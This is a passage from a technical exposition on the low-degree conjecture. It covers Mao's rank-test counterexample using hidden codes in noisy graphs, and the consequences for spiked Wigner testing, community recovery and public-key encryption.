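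### How products expose hidden structure

Without noise, Mao's planted graphs are easy to recognise by the rank modulo 2 of their n × n adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every edge. This rank is the largest number of rows that are linearly independent modulo 2. Each entry of a planted graph's matrix is B(v_i, v_j), which is linear in v_i, so the rank is at most K. A random graph has a rank close to n. For a million vertices, the planted graph's rank is at most 410,640, while the random graph's is about a million.

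This simple test fails under constant noise. A linear relation among about K rows holds in a given column only if the noise leaves all the entries involved unchanged. Since K is of order (log n)³ or more, this happens with probability smaller than any power of 1/n. To tolerate the noise, a test must use relations that involve only about log n entries in each column. But so few rows usually satisfy no linear relation, so the test needs relations between products of entries.

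In a small example, each vertex has two hidden bits u and w, and its edges to three other vertices are u, w and u·w. The sum mod 2 of any one, two or three of these edges can be 0 or 1, so no linear relation holds. But the third edge is always the product of the first two. If the edges were independent coin flips, this would hold only half the time.

A larger example shows how a computer can detect such structure without knowing what the relations are. Suppose 500 vertices each have a different string of ten hidden bits. Each vertex's edges to 40 other vertices, called anchors, are given by 40 unknown quadratic polynomials in its bits. Each of the 500 vertices then gets a column containing the number 1, its 40 anchor edges and the products of all 780 pairs of those edges.

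If the edges are coin flips, the 500 columns are almost certainly linearly independent. If the edges come from the hidden bits, each product of two edges is a polynomial of degree at most 4 in those ten bits. There are only 386 monomials of degree up to 4 in ten bits, so the matrix has rank at most 386.

| Entries in each column | Length of column | Rank for coin flips | Rank for hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|
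| 1 and the anchor edges | 41 | 41 | at most 41 |
| 1, the anchor edges and their products in pairs | 821 | 500 | at most 386 |

Without the products, the two cases look the same. The products add hundreds of rows, but in the planted case these rows still all come from the same 386 monomials.

Mao notes that a related phenomenon appears in attacks on encryption schemes that disguise a Reed–Solomon code. If the code's polynomials have 20 coefficients, the product of any two has at most 39, so the entry-by-entry products of codewords span at most 39 dimensions. For a random code of the same dimension, these products would usually span 210 dimensions if the codewords are long enough.

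### The rank test

Mao's test applies this idea to a graph whose edges may be noisy:

1. Choose T anchor vertices, where T is a constant multiple of log n, and √n other vertices.
2. For each of the √n vertices, list its T possible edges to the anchors as bits.
3. Compute every product of at most s of these bits, where s is a smaller multiple of log n. The products for one vertex form a column.
4. Compute the rank modulo 2 of the matrix with these √n columns, and answer "planted" if the rank is below √n.

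All vertices have the same role, so any of them can serve as anchors. The test therefore doesn't need the search over possible code vertices that made Buhai and colleagues' test slow.

Under Q, the lists of anchor edges are independent random strings of T bits. There are √n columns, and the number of products is larger by a factor of a power of n. A 2022 theorem by Siddharth Bhandari, Prahladh Harsha, Ramprasad Saptharishi and Srikanth Srinivasan implies that the columns are almost certainly linearly independent when their number is at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of the number of products. The rank is therefore almost certainly √n, and the test outputs "null".

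Under P without noise, the edge between an anchor with fixed string v and vertex j is B(v, v_j). Since B is linear, this is a sum of some of the bits of v_j, and hence a polynomial of degree at most r in the m hidden bits of vertex j. A product of up to s anchor edges is a polynomial of degree at most rs in those bits. The rank is therefore at most the number of monomials of degree up to rs in m bits, however many anchors the test uses.

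This lets Mao choose the constants in order. He first makes s small enough that there are fewer than n^(1/4) such monomials, then adds anchors until there are more than √n products. Adding anchors increases the number of products without changing the limit on the planted rank, so the rank is √n under Q but less than n^(1/4) under P.

### Why the test survives noise

Resampling an edge can destroy the polynomial relations in its column, but a column stays intact if none of its T anchor edges are resampled. This happens with probability (1−ε)^T, which is n to a small negative power because T is a constant multiple of log n. If ε is small enough, more than n^(1/4) of the √n columns stay intact.

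The intact columns still have rank less than n^(1/4), because the monomial-counting bound applies to them. Each damaged column can raise the rank by at most 1. With suitable constants, the number of intact columns far exceeds their rank, so the total rank stays below √n. The test does not require knowing the noise rate or which columns are intact.

The example with 500 vertices works the same way. If the noise resamples 0.5% of the edges, a vertex keeps all its 40 anchor edges with probability 0.995^40, or 82%. About 409 columns are then intact and have rank at most 386. The 91 damaged columns add at most 91 to the rank, so the total is at most 477, still below 500. With 1% noise, only about 334 columns would be intact, and this argument would no longer guarantee a rank below 500.

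The rank test is Gaussian elimination applied to products, so Hopkins's noise condition was supposed to exclude it. The condition fails because constant noise leaves many blocks of about log n entries untouched. The list-decoding test of Buhai and colleagues works for the same reason, since each data vertex stores its pair (α, β) in about 2 log₂ n edges. In both cases a polynomial number of blocks survive, and the algorithm tolerates the rest as errors.

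The rank test is also fast. The matrix has √n columns and n^c rows, for a constant c between 1/2 and 1, so Gaussian elimination takes about n^(1+c) steps, which is less than the n²/2 entries of the graph. Including the time to read the whole graph, the test takes O(n²). A version with n^(1/4) columns reads about n^(1/4)·log n entries and runs in less than n steps, although it may need a lower noise rate.

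### Arrays and Gaussian data

Mao's counterexample extends to arrays with an entry for every group of k vertices, for any fixed k of at least 2. The form B then takes k strings instead of two, and each anchor becomes a group of k − 1 vertices. Once those vertices are fixed, the entry is again a polynomial of degree at most r in the hidden bits of the remaining vertex, so the test is unchanged. The case k = 1 is different because the theorem of Hsieh, Kane and co-authors on lists of bits applies.

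Both refutations also apply to Gaussian data. Writing each entry of the graph as +1 or −1 and multiplying it by the absolute value of an independent standard Gaussian gives independent standard Gaussians under Q. Under P, every small set of entries still has the same distribution as under Q, so the advantage remains zero.

The noise is now the kind that Holmgren and Wein proposed for Gaussian data. A test can use just the signs of the numbers, and weak noise flips few of them. At noise level δ = 0.01, for example, about 3.2% of the signs flip, which has the same effect as resampling 6.4% of the bits. So this version of the conjecture is also false, provided the noise is weak enough for the original test to work.

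### Limits of the polynomial-time counterexample

Mao's theorem guarantees only that some fixed positive noise rate works, which is enough to refute the conjecture. But the rates in the proof are extremely low. For the explicit construction with r = 3, the inequalities the proof needs hold only up to a noise rate of about four in a billion.

The same inequalities allow the test to multiply at most about 0.018·log₂ n anchor edges, so it would not multiply even two until n passed about 10^33. A sharper analysis might improve both figures, but the current proof gives no working test for graphs of realistic size. The theorem also leaves open whether a polynomial-time counterexample on graphs exists at a noise rate such as 1%.

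The planted distribution is also artificial. The construction deliberately plants an algebraic relation, whereas a typical planted problem hides a dense group of vertices or a direction of unusual variance. The low-degree advantage is zero only for degrees up to a power of log n, compared with nearly n in the quasi-polynomial counterexample.

Generating the planted graphs is also difficult. In the original proof, Mao shows that suitable functions and points exist but gives no fast way to find them. His sampler therefore needs advice, meaning extra information that depends only on n and is supplied in advance. The advice describes the functions and points in about n·(log n)^r bits. A random choice of points almost always works, but no one knows a fast way to confirm that a particular choice contains no small group of strings that adds up to zero.

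The explicit version removes most of this difficulty. It uses functions that a computer can construct in polynomial time and derives the points from a random seed of about (log n)^r bits, so the only advice it needs is a good seed. An exhaustive search can find one, but not in polynomial time. No one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can generate such a counterexample without advice. The planted graphs of Buhai and colleagues need no advice, since a computer can draw a random polynomial and write its values into the edges.

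The conjecture doesn't require the planted distribution to be easy to generate, so the need for advice doesn't affect the refutation. The rank test uses no advice, because it doesn't depend on the functions or the points. Mao reports that he used OpenAI's GPT 5.4, GPT 5.6 and GPT 6, that discussions with GPT 5.6 led to the final construction and the rank argument, and that he checked every proof himself.

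## What rests on the conjecture, and can it be repaired?

Low-degree bounds are theorems about polynomials, and they remain true despite the counterexamples. For example, polynomials of degree somewhat above log n still provably fail to detect planted cliques of size n^0.4. The counterexamples only refute the general rule that all fast algorithms fail when low-degree polynomials do.

Some papers assume a version of the conjecture in their proofs. Mao lists such results on testing errors, community recovery, graph matching and mixed sparse regression. If the version assumed in a proof is false, that proof no longer establishes its result.

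### The best trade-off between the two errors

Moitra and Wein (2023), in *Precise Error Rates for Computationally Efficient Testing*, ask how well a fast test can do when only weak detection is possible. They study the spiked Wigner model, in which the data are a symmetric n × n matrix

Y = λ·xxᵀ/|x|² + W.

Here W is Gaussian noise with entries of variance 1/n, and the coordinates of the spike x are independent draws from a known distribution. If λ is above 1, the largest eigenvalue gives strong detection. If λ is below 1, no known fast test achieves strong detection, although exhaustive search does when the spike is sparse enough.

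The best known fast test for λ below 1 adds up −ln(1 − λμ + λ²) over all eigenvalues μ of Y. If it may raise a false alarm with probability α, it detects the signal with probability

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α) − √(½·ln(1/(1−λ²)))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. For λ = 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 5%, this is 23%. Under their conjecture, Moitra and Wein prove that no test running in time exp(n^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0, beats this curve at any point.

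The proof uses the ratio R(f) = E_P[f] / √E_Q[f²]. The largest R² among polynomials of degree D is Adv_D² + 1. This tends to (1−λ²)^(−1/2) whenever D grows with n but more slowly than n/log n. For λ = 0.9, the limit is 2.29.

A test also yields a function with a large ratio. If its false alarm probability is α and its detection probability is β, let f equal β/α when the test answers "planted" and (1−β)/(1−α) when it answers "null". Then

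R(f)² = β²/α + (1−β)²/(1−α),

which is 1.69 for the eigenvalue test with α = 5%. On its own, this leaves room for improvement, because R² would reach 2.29 only at a detection rate of 30%. But Moitra and Wein combine the eigenvalue tests for many false alarm rates into a single function, and its R² comes arbitrarily close to 2.29. A fast test above the curve at even one point would push R² past that limit.

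Their conjecture, which rules this out, is that in this model no function computable in time about exp(n^a) has a larger limiting ratio than the best polynomials of degree n^b, for any b > a. Hopkins's conjecture concerns only strong detection, so it would not imply this one even if it were true.

The first version of their conjecture was false. In March 2025 Ansh Nagda found a counterexample, a function that tests for one particular spike. Suppose that λ = 0.9 and 5% of the spike's coordinates are non-zero on average. The function outputs 1 if the top-left entry of Y is at least about 0.9, and 0 otherwise. With probability about e^(−0.05n), the spike's only non-zero coordinate is the first, and the function then has a good chance of outputting 1. Pure noise produces such a large entry with probability about e^(−0.20n). R is the first probability divided by the square root of the second,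 or about e^(0.05n), so it grows without limit even though the function almost never detects a spike.

Moitra and Wein now require f to take values between 1/B and B for some constant B. Their proof uses only such functions, so the theorem still holds. The codes hidden in graphs don't contradict the revised conjecture, because it concerns only the spiked Wigner model. But a general conjecture no longer supports it, and the main evidence for it is that no one has found a better fast test for this model.

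### Recovering communities

*Low degree conjecture implies sharp computational thresholds in stochastic block model* (Ding, Hua and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to recovery. Its graphs have n vertices, k communities and average degree d, and the edge probabilities within and across communities differ by εd/n. The Kesten–Stigum threshold is then ε²d = k².

An algorithm outputs a matrix of guesses about which pairs of vertices share a community. Its recovery rate is the correlation with the true matrix that it achieves with constant probability. Random guessing gives a rate of about 1/√n, while above the threshold, polynomial-time algorithms achieve a constant rate. Assuming a version of the low-degree conjecture, Ding and colleagues prove that for a constant number of communities, no algorithm running in time exp(n^0.99) achieves a rate of n^−0.49 when ε²d ≤ 0.99k². For a million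 vertices, that rate is about 0.00115, compared with 0.001 for guessing.

A bound on strong detection cannot give this result directly. A recovery algorithm that works with constant probability seems to provide only a weak test, and weak detection is already easy below the threshold by counting triangles. Ding and colleagues therefore turn the recovery algorithm into a test that almost never raises a false alarm:

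1. Set aside a small random fraction of the edges.
2. Run the recovery algorithm on the remaining graph.
3. Answer "planted" if the edges set aside fall within the recovered communities clearly more often than chance allows.

The test succeeds with constant probability on a graph with communities. Its false alarm probability on a purely random graph is exponentially small in a power of n, because the recovered communities are almost independent of the edges set aside. R is therefore very large for this test, although it stays bounded for low-degree polynomials.

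The assumption is that this cannot happen for block models. Under this assumption, if R is bounded for all polynomials of degree n^δ, it is also bounded for every function computable in time exp(n^δ) that takes values between 0 and 1 and whose mean under P is at least a constant. The condition on the mean excludes Nagda's bets on rare events.

This assumption pairs long running times with high degrees, as does the wider form of the conjecture that Buhai and colleagues disproved. Their counterexample uses a hidden code, not a block model, so it does not refute this assumption, which again lacks general support. If the number of communities grows with n, the low-degree bound on R grows too, so Ding and colleagues need the stronger assumption that no quickly computable function exceeds the best polynomial's ratio by more than a constant factor.

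The stronger assumption also implies a limit on how well a fast algorithm can estimate the matrix of edge probabilities. Its total squared error must be at least about kd/4, while the best known fast method has an error of order kd. Exhaustive search achieves an error of about d·log k + k², which is much smaller when k is large and d is larger than k.

Other results on recovery hold whether or not the conjecture is true, though they cover only polynomials. Youngtak Sohn and Alexander Wein proved that polynomials of degree up to a power of n cannot achieve a constant recovery rate below the threshold. According to *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026), their bound covers up to about n^(1/8) communities. *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (2025) gives low-degree evidence for the same threshold up to about √n communities, beyond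 which the threshold changes.

### Encryption

Cryptographers use low-degree bounds to support the assumptions behind new encryption schemes. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. One way to build such a scheme is to plant a pattern in the public key and use its location as the secret key. The scheme is secure only if nobody else can detect the pattern.

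Bogdanov, Kothari and Rosen (2023), in *Public-Key Encryption, Local Pseudorandom Generators, and the Low-Degree Method*, propose a scheme of this kind. The public key is a list of m groups of five positions in an n-bit string. To encrypt a 0, the sender draws a random string and sends one bit for each group, namely

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄·x₅ modulo 2,

where x₁ to x₅ are the bits at the group's five positions. To encrypt a 1, the sender sends m random bits.

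The secret key is the location of many planted sets of groups, called hyperloops. Within a hyperloop, each position that appears among the first three positions of a group appears there in exactly two groups, as in the dependency of four XOR equations. Adding the hyperloop's bits modulo 2 therefore cancels everything except the products. For a hyperloop of eight groups, the sum is 0 with probability 50.2% when the message is 0, and 50% when it is 1. The receiver knows enough hyperloops to detect this difference.

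The low-degree calculation helped shape this design. If the hyperloops were random and independent instead of copies of one well-chosen hyperloop, the key would contain noticeably too many small dense patterns, and counting them would break the scheme. A successful polynomial is an attack, so this use of the method doesn't depend on any conjecture.

The calculation is weaker as evidence of security. A planted hyperloop has about 0.36·log n groups, and the proof rules out detection only by polynomials of degree below that number. Hopkins's conjecture requires a degree of at least (log n)^(1+c), so it would not have covered the scheme even if it were true. The proof cannot be extended to higher degrees, because counting hyperloops of the planted size is itself a polynomial test for them.

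Bogdanov and colleagues also note that the method does not model algebraic attacks. For example, every polynomial of degree below n has the same average over random n-bit strings with an even number of ones as over those with an odd number. They recommend the method as a guide to design and a sanity check.

Algebraic attacks matter more in cryptography than in statistics. A cryptographic key is often useful because it satisfies equations, whereas a cluster or a dense group of vertices need not satisfy any. In cryptography, the planted structure must be easy to recognise for anyone who knows where it is, as with the codes in the counterexamples.

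One proposal for secret sharing, which splits a secret among several people, assumes that it is hard to tell whether a large random graph on n vertices contains a given random graph on k vertices. *Low-degree Security of the Planted Random Subgraph Problem* (2024) proves that polynomials of degree up to almost (log n)² fail to detect the planted graph whenever k is at most n^(1−c) for a fixed c > 0. This range is much wider than in planted clique, where it stops near √n.

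The noisy equations of Błasiok and colleagues show how far such evidence can mislead. This result doesn't break the encryption scheme that Ghosal, Hair, Jain and Sahai based on a similar assumption in 2025, because that scheme uses arithmetic modulo a large prime and a particular family of expanders. It also doesn't affect schemes that use random equations, like that of Bogdanov and colleagues.

Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch*, strengthened the counterexample. Their version uses only polynomially many equations, each with a constant number of variables. Their test detects a planted system even if an adversary corrupts almost half of the right-hand sides. OpenAI's Codex, running ChatGPT 6 Astra, found the construction.

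They also turned the construction into an encryption scheme by hiding the special equations among many random ones. The receiver knows where they are and applies the test to them alone. The scheme's security assumes that nobody else can detect the hidden equations and that random noisy equations are hard to solve. In support of the first assumption, Hair and Sahai prove that polynomials of degree up to n^(1−ε) fail to detect the hidden equations, where n is the number of variables in the hidden system. They analyse algebraic attacks separately. One such attack measures the dimension spanned by entry-by-entry products of codewords, a quantity similar to the one in Mao's rank test. They prove that the number of equations almost always determines this dimension, so measuring it does not help an attacker detect the hidden equations.

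### Possible repairs

Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude low-dimensional algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can still detect after noise is added. This condition would remove the known counterexamples, but it is circular as stated, because the conjecture is meant to predict whether a fast algorithm exists. Mao leaves finding a natural condition as an open problem. Excluding only the structure that his rank test detects might not be enough, since Buhai and colleagues detect their hidden polynomial by list decoding instead.

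Another option is to require that a fast algorithm can generate the planted data. This would exclude Mao's example as it stands, but the example could meet the requirement if someone found a better way of choosing the hidden points.

Requiring more noise would also exclude Mao's example, which is proved only for extremely low noise rates. But codes can tolerate much more noise, and Hair and Sahai's test works with nearly half the bits wrong, although their equations lack the symmetry that the conjecture requires. A conjecture with, say, 10% noise would therefore assume, without proof, that no code gives a working test when the problem has both that symmetry and that much noise.

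Requiring stronger symmetry does repair the conjecture for lists of bits, as Hsieh and co-authors proved, but it also removes the gaps that the conjecture was meant to explain. Permuting all the edges of a graph would preserve only the number of edges, so it would destroy a hidden clique as well as a hidden code. A useful symmetry would have to destroy codes and preserve cliques, but renaming the vertices preserves both.

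For Gaussian matrices, invariance under rotations is a natural candidate, because the eigenvalues then contain all the useful information and the signs of the entries cannot hide a code. This condition would cover spikes in a uniformly random direction but exclude sparse ones. The null entries would still have to be independent, because the matrices with one small positive eigenvalue are also invariant under rotations.

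The most cautious repair is to state a separate conjecture for each problem, as Moitra and Wein did for the spiked Wigner model. A counterexample to one conjecture then does not refute the others, and researchers know exactly which algorithm would refute each one. Nagda's refutation and the quick correction show that such conjectures are testable. But they do not predict what happens in new problems, and those predictions were the main attraction of a general conjecture. Reductions can partly make up for this. For example, Nagda and Raghavendra derive low-degree predictions for a family of modified clique problems from the planted clique conjecture alone.

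### Checks for a new problem

Wein warns against overconfidence in hardness conjectures based on low-degree bounds. Several checks can show how strongly a particular bound supports such a conjecture. For example, in the spiked cumulant model with random signs, β = 10 and d = 1,000, the low-degree threshold is of order d², or a million samples. A researcher with 100,000 samples might want to know whether fast detection is possible.

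1. Can any test succeed? Exhaustive search needs about 1,400 samples, so the signal is detectable in principle.
2. Are the null entries independent? Yes, they are independent Gaussians. Robust subspace recovery fails this check.
3. Does the problem keep its form if every entry gets a little more noise? Yes, because extra noise only lowers β. For exact signs, where β is infinite, the answer is no, and lattice reduction succeeds with 1,001 samples.
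4. Does P treat all items of the same kind alike? Yes, permuting the samples or the coordinates changes nothing. However, the rectangular counterexample of Buhai and colleagues has the same symmetry, so passing this check proves little.
5. Does the bound reach a high enough degree, and does some polynomial succeed above the threshold? Yes to both: the bound covers degrees slightly above log n, and a polynomial of degree 4 succeeds well above d² samples.
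6. Does the signal satisfy equations that linear algebra could exploit? With exact signs, every sample y satisfies (u·y)² = 1, where u is the hidden direction. This equation is linear in the 500,500 distinct products u_i·u_j, so Gaussian elimination on it needs more than 500,500 samples, which is still of order d². With β = 10, (u·y)² varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.59, so the equation is useless for exact elimination.
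7. Is there evidence that doesn't come from polynomials? Yes, the lattice-based hardness of the related problem with many equally spaced values.

With β = 10, the bound passes these checks, and it is good evidence that no fast algorithm will succeed with 100,000 samples.
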